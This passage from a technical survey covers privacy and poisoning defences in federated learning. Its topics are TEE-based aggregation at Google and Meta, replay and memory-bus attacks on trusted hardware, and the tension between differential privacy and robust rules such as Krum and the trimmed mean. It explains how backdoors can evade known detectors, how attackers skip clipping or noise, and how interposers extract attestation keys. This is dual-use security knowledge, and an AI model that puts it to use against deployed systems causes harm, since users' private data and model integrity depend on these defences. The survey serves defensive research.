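The extra 2C is the same for every pair, so Multi-Krum selects the same clients as it would from the true distances. Suppose two clients hold 5 and 2 and their masks are 10 and 4, so C is (10 − 4)² = 36. GPU 1 receives 15 and 6 and computes their squared difference, 81. GPU 2 receives −5 and −2 and computes 9. The total is 90, which equals 2 × 9 + 2 × 36, where 9 is the true squared distance.

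In tests with 64 clients and small image classifiers, this was more than six times faster than checking for outliers entirely inside SGX. Most of the remaining overhead came from masking and encrypting the updates on a single processor thread.

The masks hide updates only approximately. Hashemi and colleagues prove that one GPU learns at most

½ log(1 + v/σ²)

about each entry, where v is the variance of the entry and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the noise has 100 times the standard deviation of the entries, an update with a million entries leaks at most about 72 bits. The proof treats the masks as independent of one another, which isn't quite true of vectors chosen to be equally far apart.

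A more serious weakness is that privacy depends on the two GPUs not sharing what they receive. Anyone who has both masked values can average them to remove the mask, as in (15 − 5)/2 = 5. In the experiment both GPUs were in the same server, so an operator who could read one could presumably read the other. Two-server systems make the same assumption, but different organisations can run their servers.

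Memory is now a much smaller problem. *SeSeMI* (2024), another paper on running models in enclaves, gives the limit as 512 GB per processor. According to *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new design for server TEEs, the original SGX could not grow beyond 256 MB without excessive overhead, so its larger successors dropped several protections, including one that had stopped attackers from putting old data back into memory.

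### Watching which addresses a program uses

Encrypting a TEE's memory hides its contents but not which parts of it the program is using. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that an attacker with physical access can read memory addresses as they travel between the processor and memory. On some TEEs, the server's operating software can also track which blocks of memory a program uses.

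*OLIVE* (2022) deals with a leak that occurs when clients send only some entries of their updates to save bandwidth. The enclave adds each entry to the matching place in memory, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal which parameters the client changed and, for many language models, which words the client typed.

If clients send complete updates, the enclave can process every entry in the same order, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal nothing about the values. Computing a median is less safe because an ordinary sorting program takes different steps for different data. The fixed sorting sequences used in encrypted systems would also prevent this leak, but they are somewhat slower. Oblivious RAM can disguise the addresses accessed by any program, but *Confidential Federated Computations* notes that it has significant overhead.

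### What production systems compute

A trusted execution environment could run any robust aggregation rule, but the production systems that Meta and Google describe only add up data or train on it, while limiting each contribution and adding noise. None of these descriptions includes Krum, a median or a backdoor detector.

In Meta's system for gathering statistics, the TEE sums the devices' answers, withholds results below a threshold and adds noise. Srinivas and colleagues kept the TEE's code this simple so that outsiders could audit it. They tested the system on nearly 100 million Android devices.

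Google first used its system to find new words that people type in Gboard. In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a second use in Recorder, a transcription app. A language model inside the TEE sorts transcripts by topic, and only noisy totals leave the TEE. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production workloads of this type ran only on CPUs, with a four-billion-parameter model and batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. Using GPUs or Google's own AI chips was still future work.

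Google now also trains Gboard models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. A program inside TEEs does all the training, and the operator sees only the noisy models that the program releases. The policy attached to each upload contains the program's full text.

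Phones no longer have to stay connected while they train, so many more can contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and had a stronger privacy guarantee, with no loss of typing speed. The largest models so far have 10 million parameters.

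This design stretches the usual meaning of federated learning because the data leaves the phone. Daly and colleagues define the term by the control clients keep over their data rather than by where the computation happens.

The program in the TEE computes every update itself and limits its size, which also rules out some poisoning attacks without any check on updates. A malicious client can't multiply its update by 100 or construct one directly, but it can still upload poisoned text. Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers under a norm bound can do much of their damage with mislabelled examples alone.

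Adding a robust rule would be technically easy, but it would conflict with how outsiders verify these systems' privacy. Google can keep secret any code that processes one person's data at a time, because the noise protects people whatever that code does. Code that compares clients could break this guarantee, so outsiders would have to be able to read it. Attackers could read it too, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how an attacker who knows a detector can train a backdoor to evade it. The operator could keep some settings secret, such as the threshold for rejecting an update, by loading them at run time.

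### Replaying a round

A TEE depends on the operator to deliver its messages and store its data. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how a dishonest operator can exploit this. The operator completes a round, restores the TEE to an earlier state, and runs the round again without one client. If the aggregation rule is a plain average, the difference between the two results reveals that client's update.

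The attack also works on Krum. If leaving out a client changes the result, Krum had selected that client's update. The operator can then remove this client permanently and look for the next one. Wu and colleagues give an upper bound of (k − 1)! runs for k clients, but their procedure tests each remaining client only once before removing one, so about 1,200 runs would be enough for a round of 50.

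Google's ledger prevents such replays by recording how often each program has used the data. In the Gboard system, a training program that crashes can resume only from a point after its last published result, so it can't publish a second version of that result with different noise.

An operator can also withhold honest clients' messages until malicious clients are in the majority, which defeats any robust rule. Wu and colleagues found that Google's 2024 design doesn't prevent this. Their own system uses 2f + 1 servers with TEEs, up to f of which may be malicious. The server leading a round can't start aggregating until f + 1 servers have confirmed that it has all the updates they received. At least one of those servers is honest, so the leader can't leave clients out unnoticed. The system ran on 50 machines with up to 3,400 clients and performed about as well as a single TEE.

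### Attacks on the memory bus

All these systems rely on the chip maker to build secure processors and protect its signing keys, and on outsiders to find flaws in the published code. *Confidential Federated Computations* argues that a hardware failure would expose people only if someone running the platform exploited it. The paper excludes physical attacks from its guarantees, on the grounds that they require great sophistication and have no known remedy.

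In 2025, researchers showed that such attacks can be cheap. Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025) uses a $50 interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory, to redirect protected addresses. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with older contents. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.

WireTap is a passive attack that extracts the key SGX uses to sign quotes. Its interposer costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended this approach to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX and SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers obtained secret attestation keys even from fully updated machines that still counted as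 trusted.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine. An attacker can use it to sign a quote for a program that isn't running in a TEE. The signature is valid, the hash matches the published code, and the encryption key belongs to the attacker. Every check in step 3 succeeds, so the client sends the attacker its update. Guarding one data centre doesn't prevent this if clients also accept quotes from machines elsewhere.

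At least one federated learning design depended on a system that WireTap put at risk. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* runs Krum, the trimmed mean and the median inside TEEs on Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs. According to SC Media, Secret was one of two networks that an attacker could infiltrate with a stolen key.

The chip makers didn't promise a fix. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its products are not designed to protect against such physical attacks. Particle News reported that AMD took the same position and that the researchers knew of no real-world use of the TEE.fail attack. According to the security firm Hacken, Intel pointed to a memory-protection mode on newer processors that helps against redirected addresses. That mode would not obviously stop a device that only reads memory traffic, and the attack worked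 on some processors of the same generation.

Google kept expanding its use of TEEs in 2026. In slides, Tandon promises confidentiality but adds the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware". The Gboard training system runs on SEV-SNP and TDX, both targets of the TEE.fail attack, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have limitations.

The system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 protects clients better by keeping each client's data encrypted even inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and decrypting only the noisy total. Breaking the hardware alone therefore doesn't expose individuals. But a program in the TEE can't run a poisoning defence such as Krum on updates that it can't read, so protecting clients against a broken TEE brings back the conflict between secure aggregation and poisoning defences.

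### Trusted hardware compared with cryptography

TEEs are far more practical for any rule more complex than a norm bound. Each client uploads one encrypted copy of its update, and the server does the rest inside the TEE, which avoids the gigabytes of traffic that Krum needs in PRoVeFL. TEEs also simplify norm bounds, because the program in the TEE can measure and clip the update, so the client doesn't have to prove that its update is within the bound.

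A TEE also makes it easier to change the aggregation rule. Moving from Krum to a trimmed mean under encryption can require a new protocol and a new security proof. With a TEE, the operator publishes a new program, and clients decide whether to accept its hash.

The drawback of a TEE is that breaking it can expose every update it processes at once, and a passive interposer may leave no trace. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues or a two-server system, a dishonest server must collude with other parties to read a client's update. In the new Gboard system, a break would expose people's training data itself, which is worse than exposing updates. Google limits the damage by deleting the decryption keys after a set time, such as 30 days, but this is only a best effort because a TEE has no reliable clock of its own.

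Hospitals might reasonably accept this risk if a body they all trust keeps the server in a locked room, but phone users have to trust the physical security of data centres they will never see.

### Attesting the clients

Clients can also run TEEs to prove to the server that they trained as instructed. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, which is designed to run training inside SGX enclaves at each participating organisation. The server checks which code produced an update before including it. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) likewise uses attestation against malicious clients. PPFL, an earlier system, also trains inside a TEE on the client's device, but *Voltran* (2024) notes that it doesn't address poisoning.

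If the attestation holds, a client cannot scale up its update, use wrong masks or misreport the weights that RFA needs for its geometric median. Plain secure aggregation would then be safe from crafted updates without any inspection by the server.

This is difficult on phones. *Confidential Federated Computations* explains that Google doesn't use TEEs on devices because few devices have suitable ones, and because the code has to run inside other companies' apps. Physical attacks are also a greater threat on client devices than on the server, because a malicious hospital already owns the machine used to verify its honesty, while an attacker who wants to tap a server's memory has to get into the data centre.

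Even perfect hardware can't show that the training data hasn't been poisoned. Attestation covers the program and its settings, but the machine's owner supplies the examples. The backdoors that Zhao, Hu and Liu planted through training data alone would pass attestation, because the approved program would train on the poisoned examples and its quote would still be valid.

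## Differential privacy as help and hindrance

The production systems in the previous section add random noise to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can affect the model. A model that barely depends on a client reveals little about that client's data. For the same reason, a malicious client shouldn't be able to do the model much harm, even if nobody inspects the updates. But noise also makes honest updates look less alike, which hinders a server that does inspect them.

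### What client-level differential privacy guarantees

Call two collections of client data adjacent if they differ only in the data of one client. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies client-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all adjacent collections D and D′ and every set S of possible results. Suppose some result has a 1% chance. If ε is 0.1, changing one client's data can raise this to about 1.1%, and if ε is 1, to about 2.7%. A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy. The δ allows for rare failures and is usually tiny, such as one in a million.

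Many papers use a weaker, item-level version, in which adjacent collections differ in only one training example. This can leave a client exposed if its examples resemble one another. For instance, a specialised hospital's records share patterns that remain visible even if the noise hides each record.

The standard way to achieve client-level privacy has three steps:

1. Clip each client's update to length C.
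2. Add up the updates. Changing one client's data now changes the sum by at most 2C.
3. Add noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. This formula holds for ε below 1.

The noise works because shifting a wide bell curve by a small amount hardly changes the probability of any result.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, s is about 21C. With 10,000 clients, this puts noise of 0.002C in each entry of the average. But over a million entries, the noise adds up to a vector of length 2C, longer than any client's update. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new random direction each round, while honest updates tend to point in similar directions.

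These figures cover a single round. Avent and colleagues say a typical training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. To keep the same ε over T rounds, the server has to add about √T times as much noise in each round, or about 32 times as much for 1,000 rounds. Clients that take part only once or twice need much less noise to protect them.

### Adding the noise under secure aggregation

In central differential privacy, clients trust the server to clip their updates and add the noise. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) removes the need for this trust by having each client add a small share of the noise to its own update. If each of 10,000 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.21C, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.21C × √10,000 = 21C, as in the example above.

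Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so each client has to prepare its update:

1. It clips the update and scales it to a grid of whole numbers.
2. It applies a public random rotation that spreads the update evenly over all entries, so that no single entry is large enough to wrap around.
3. It rounds at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so rounding errors average out.
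4. It adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution and submits the result to secure aggregation.

The server receives only the noisy sum and reverses the rotation and scaling. Kairouz and colleagues prove that the total of these discrete noise terms is extremely close to a single discrete Gaussian. In their experiments, 16 bits per entry were enough to nearly match the accuracy of central differential privacy.

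They assume that secure aggregation always returns the correct sum and reveals nothing else. In a closely related measure of privacy, the loss per round is about

ε ≈ C / (σ√n)

for adding or removing one client, where σ is the standard deviation of each client's noise and n counts only trustworthy clients. Malicious clients can leave out their noise, or tell the server what it was so that the server can subtract it. If a tenth of the clients do this, ε rises by about 5% for everyone else, and if half do, by 41%. Designers can compensate by making every client add slightly more noise.

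### A limit on every possible attack

If we replace k malicious clients with honest ones, one at a time, each replacement changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. All k replacements together therefore change it by a factor of at most e^(kε), plus a small multiple of δ. The same factor limits how far attackers can raise a backdoor's average success rate.

| ε for the whole training run | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
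|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 12 | 148 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 20 | 148 | 22,026 |

If a model trained without attackers misclassifies the target images 2% of the time, five attackers can raise this to at most 3.3% when ε is 0.1. When ε is 1, the limit is 40% for three attackers and over 100% for five, which is no guarantee at all.

This limit applies to every attack, including backdoors for rare inputs and attacks not yet invented, whereas experiments cover only the attacks they test. However, it also restricts what the model can learn from k honest clients with unusual data. It helps only against a handful of attackers, since keeping the factor below 2 with 100 attackers would require an ε below 0.007.

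The ε in the exponent must cover the whole run, because an attacker's contributions can add up faster than the noise. If an attacker pushes in one direction, only the noise in that direction can hide the push. In the example, that noise has a standard deviation of 21C per round, while one attacker adds at most C to the sum, so the noise easily hides a single round's push. Over T rounds, the pushes add up to as much as TC, but the noise's standard deviation grows only to 21C√T. If honest training doesn't undo the damage, the total push can match the noise after about 450 rounds with one attacker, or about five with ten attackers working together.

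### Clipping with a little noise

Early tests used far too little noise for this guarantee to apply. Sun and colleagues clipped updates and added just enough noise to limit the attacks in their experiments, without aiming for privacy. They called this defence "weak" differential privacy.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* tested the same idea on text. On tweets, adding noise to a norm bound reduced backdoor accuracy from about 43% to 35%. On Reddit comments, it reduced the accuracy of two backdoors from 62% and 60% to 57% and 55%. When clients added enough noise to protect themselves individually (ε = 1.7), these accuracies fell further, to 45% and 43%. But in another test, this kind of noise reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to 62%, significantly lower than with a norm bound, with or without weak noise.

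The Reddit test combined a bound of 10 with noise of 0.015. If the server adds that noise to the average, it would need about 7,000 clients to achieve an ε of 1 for even a single round. *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted by a single client, uses the same ratio of noise to bound, 0.0015 to 1, for a defence it labels differential privacy. A backdoor that beats a defence with so little noise doesn't disprove the e^(kε) limit.

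Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried stronger settings and found that their backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping weakened it more than noise did. Researchers are still developing backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning, including those in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

### Attackers who don't clip

The e^(kε) limit on poisoning assumes that malicious clients also clip their updates. A trusted server can enforce this by clipping every update itself. Under secure aggregation, clients do their own clipping, and a malicious one can skip it and multiply its update by 100. Honest clients keep their privacy because they still clip their updates and add noise, but the limit on poisoning no longer holds unless every client proves that its hidden update is within the clipping bound.

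The noise complicates such a proof. In the example with 10,000 clients, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.21C to each of a million entries, so its noise vector has a length of about 210C. If the server checks only the length of the noisy update, it has to allow at least 210C. An attacker can then skip the noise and use the whole allowance to push in one direction. This push is ten times the standard deviation of the total noise in that direction, so a single client can overwhelm the noise in one round.

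A client therefore has to prove that its update was within C before it added noise, and that it didn't choose the noise to suit its attack. It can't show the server the noise, because the server could then subtract it. Clients can instead derive their noise from seeds that they can't choose alone and prove this in zero knowledge, though this makes the proof longer. It is simpler to have a program in a TEE add the noise, or to have each server in a two-server system add enough that its noise alone protects clients.

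### Why noise confuses robust rules

Krum and the median need individual updates rather than a sum, so if clients don't trust the server that runs them, each client has to add noise to its update before sending it. Noise with a standard deviation of s in each of a million entries has a length of about 1,000 × s, which makes two honest clients with identical updates appear about 1,400 × s apart. If updates are clipped to length C, s is 21C for ε = 0.5. The two clients then appear about 30,000C apart, although clipped updates can differ by at most 2C before noise is added.

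If an attacker adds no noise, its update is only about 1,000s from each honest client's update, closer than the honest updates are to one another. Krum would therefore select the attacker's update, whatever its direction.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed this problem for a semi-honest server that sees every noisy gradient. They used item-level privacy and counted the privacy loss of each step separately. The known proofs for robust rules require honest gradients to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient g. With noise, this condition becomes

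√(V + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) ≤ κ‖g‖

where V is the variance of honest gradients without noise, d is the number of parameters and b is the number of examples in a client's batch. The constant κ depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients.

The noise term grows with the number of parameters, d, so the batch size, b, has to grow in proportion to √d to offset it. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that batches would need more than 5,000 examples. That figure is √d alone; the full formula gives over 120,000 with 5 malicious clients out of 11, ε = 1 and the most tolerant rule they consider.

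Their experiments used this rule, which averages the most tightly clustered group of n − k gradients, and the same 5 malicious clients out of 11. The model had only 69 parameters. With batches of 500 examples, training withstood noise and an attack together. With batches of 50, it withstood either one alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the defence. With batches of 10, the noise alone significantly hampered training.

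The proofs rely on this condition, but a rule can work without meeting it, so the result shows that the known guarantees fail, not that every defence must fail. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the conflict as a practical difficulty, not a strict impossibility. They also prove that the error after T steps can grow in proportion to d/(Tb²ε²) under any rule that meets their definition of robustness. However, the worst case in that proof is a hypothetical rule that returns one honest client's gradient, so the noise of different clients never averages out.

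### The price of combining privacy and robustness

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, found the smallest error that any algorithm can achieve in this setting. Their server is again semi-honest and their privacy item-level, but ε now covers the whole run. For n clients with m examples each, k of them malicious, the error is at least of the order of

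d/(ε²nm²) + (k/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (k/n) × G²

up to logarithmic factors, where G measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another.

- The first term is the price of privacy alone. It grows with the number of parameters, because every parameter needs noise, and shrinks as more clients join.
- The third term is the price of robustness alone. The server can't distinguish k attackers from k honest clients with unusual data, and more clients don't help if the share of attackers stays the same.
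- The middle term is the extra price of having both.

The proof of the middle term combines one client's real data with made-up data for all the others. An algorithm that tolerates k malicious clients must give a good answer for every group of n − k clients that might be honest. Its answer therefore reveals the average of the one client's real data to within about n/k times the permitted error. Differential privacy limits how accurately that average can be revealed, so the permitted error can't be too small.

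The first term is d/k times as large as the middle one. With a million parameters and 10 attackers, it is 100,000 times as large, so the extra error is negligible next to the error from privacy. But this holds only for a suitable robust rule. With existing rules such as the median, the best known bounds multiply the middle term by d, which makes it k times as large as the first.

The rule that Allouah and colleagues use to match their bound checks every group of n − k clients and averages the group whose updates vary least along the direction in which they vary most. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, there are about 17 trillion such groups, so the rule is impractical.

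The lower bound applies to a simple task, estimating an average. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the bound matters more widely because, under standard assumptions, training by gradient descent reduces to estimating averages. The proof requires very strong privacy (ε below 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each), although a looser bound would hold without this condition.

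All this assumes that clients don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier results showing that privacy and robustness can help each other when the server is trusted and people's data only has to be protected in the published model.

### Lying about the noise

When clients protect their data individually, attackers also gain more influence over a plain average. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) studied systems in which people send randomised data to a collector they don't trust.

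The simplest example is randomised response. Each person has a true value of +1 or −1. They send it with probability (1 + ε)/2 and send the opposite value otherwise, which gives a privacy loss of roughly 2ε. If ε is 0.1, they send the true value 55% of the time. The average message is then a tenth of the average true value, so the collector multiplies it by ten.

This also multiplies the attackers' messages by ten. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people want to raise the result. If they lie about their values but randomise honestly, they can raise it by at most 0.02. If they skip the randomisation and always send +1, they can raise it by up to 0.11.

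Cheu and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can avoid the problem if each client sends a single message without seeing the others' messages. Among n clients, k attackers can always shift the average gradient by about k/(εn), and the best protocol limits them to roughly that. If ε is 0.1, the estimate can become worthless when around 10% of clients are attackers. Word counts are even more vulnerable. With a dictionary of 10,000 words and the same ε, attackers can distort the frequencies roughly 1,000 times as much as they could by lying only about their own words.

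Cheu and colleagues recommend either checking that clients randomise correctly, for example by software attestation, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted server. Secure aggregation with distributed noise is one way to imitate such a server. It hides each client among the others, so each client needs to add far less noise and the server doesn't have to magnify any client's message.

### Noise that cancels between clients

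*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) uses a milder form of the masks in secure aggregation. Its system, CafCor, assumes a semi-honest server that may collude with all the malicious clients, who must be in the minority. Each pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate Gaussian noise, which one client adds to its clipped gradient and the other subtracts from its own. Each client also adds independent noise.

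CafCor's noise is much smaller than the masks in secure aggregation, so the server can still run a robust rule on the noisy updates it receives. Most of the noise cancels when the server averages the updates. The remaining noise includes the noise that honest clients share with malicious ones, because malicious clients can omit their half.

The robust rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those that lie far from the rest along it. It repeats this up to 2k times and returns the weighted average from the repetition with the least variation along its direction of greatest variation. This suits noisy updates better than measuring their total distance, because the noise spreads over all directions while colluding attackers tend to shift their updates in one. The theoretical error is about n times as large with the trimmed mean.

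In the tests, 5 of 100 clients were malicious and the model had 431,080 parameters. CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, which was as accurate as central differential privacy without attackers. When clients added only independent noise, accuracy hardly exceeded 30%, even with no attackers. If the malicious clients gave the server their seeds, CafCor's accuracy on digits fell by 8%.

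However, these tests used client-level values of ε between 26 and 40. Even at 26.4, e^ε is about 300 billion, so the formal guarantee places practically no limit on what the model reveals about a client. The tests show that the cancelling noise preserves accuracy, but they don't show that it does so at a meaningful level of privacy.

### How far one client can move a robust rule

A server that clients trust can run the robust rule on exact updates and add noise only to the result. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, by Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, assumes such a server. This approach protects clients only from one another and from outsiders who study the published models.

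The noise has to cover the rule's sensitivity, which is how far its output can move when one honest client's data changes. For clipped updates, Krum's output can move by 2C. Suppose three clients hold C and two hold −C. Krum returns C, but if one of the three changes to −C, it returns −C. The table shows what this means for 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious:

| Rule | Sensitivity | With 1,000 clients, 250 malicious |
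|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2C/n | 0.002C |
| Trimmed mean | 2C/(n − 2k) | 0.004C |
| Krum, geometric median | 2C | 2C |

Krum therefore needs 500 times as much noise as the trimmed mean. This is as much as a single client would add to protect itself without a trusted server, so having 1,000 clients does not reduce the noise. The trimmed mean needs less because it averages n − 2k values, and one client can shift that average only slightly.

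Xiang and colleagues list a sensitivity of 2C√d for the coordinate-wise median, but their argument for the trimmed mean implies that 2C is enough. If they used the larger value in their experiments, they added far more noise to the median than necessary, although even noise scaled to 2C would probably have ruined its accuracy.

Their algorithm, ByzULDP, reduces the sensitivity further by mixing each client's message with the previous round's result. If the mixture contains 90% of that result, which is already public, one client can affect only the other 10%, so the server needs only a tenth of the noise. Each client's data also counts for less in any one round, but its effect builds up over several rounds. In their analysis, the error from the noise grows with the number of rounds if this mixing is left out.

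They also prove a lower bound. Apart from the unavoidable (k/n) × G², the error is at least of the order of

(1 + k/n) × dG² ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − k)²)

If a quarter of the clients are malicious, this is only 2.2 times what it would be with none. ByzULDP matches the bound up to constants for strongly convex problems, but a gap remains for other problems, including training neural networks.

The trimmed mean was the most accurate rule in tests with differential privacy on images of digits and clothing, where 250 of 1,000 clients were malicious. Of the rules tested inside ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and one based on clipping reached a meaningful accuracy. CafCor was also less accurate than the trimmed mean, but it has the harder task of protecting clients from the server.

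Trust in the server makes a large difference to the error that privacy causes. This comparison ignores constants and logarithmic factors and assumes 1,000 clients, 50 of them malicious:

| Who adds the noise | What clients have to trust | Error from privacy | Compared with a trusted server and no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client independently | Nobody | d/(nε²) | 1,000 times |
| Clients in cancelling pairs (CafCor) | Honest clients to keep their seeds secret | (k + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 51 times |
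| The server, after a trimmed mean (ByzULDP) | The server | (1 + k/n)d/(n²ε²) | 1.05 times |

ByzULDP's privacy definition considers changes only to honest clients' data and treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed, so its guarantee doesn't limit poisoning by a factor of e^(kε). The trimmed mean has to provide all the protection against attackers.

ByzULDP also requires a server that sees every update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. A program in a trusted execution environment could take the server's place, if clients trust the hardware. Outsiders would then have to check that the noise matches the aggregation rule. If the operator replaced the trimmed mean with Krum and left the noise unchanged, ε could become hundreds of times larger.
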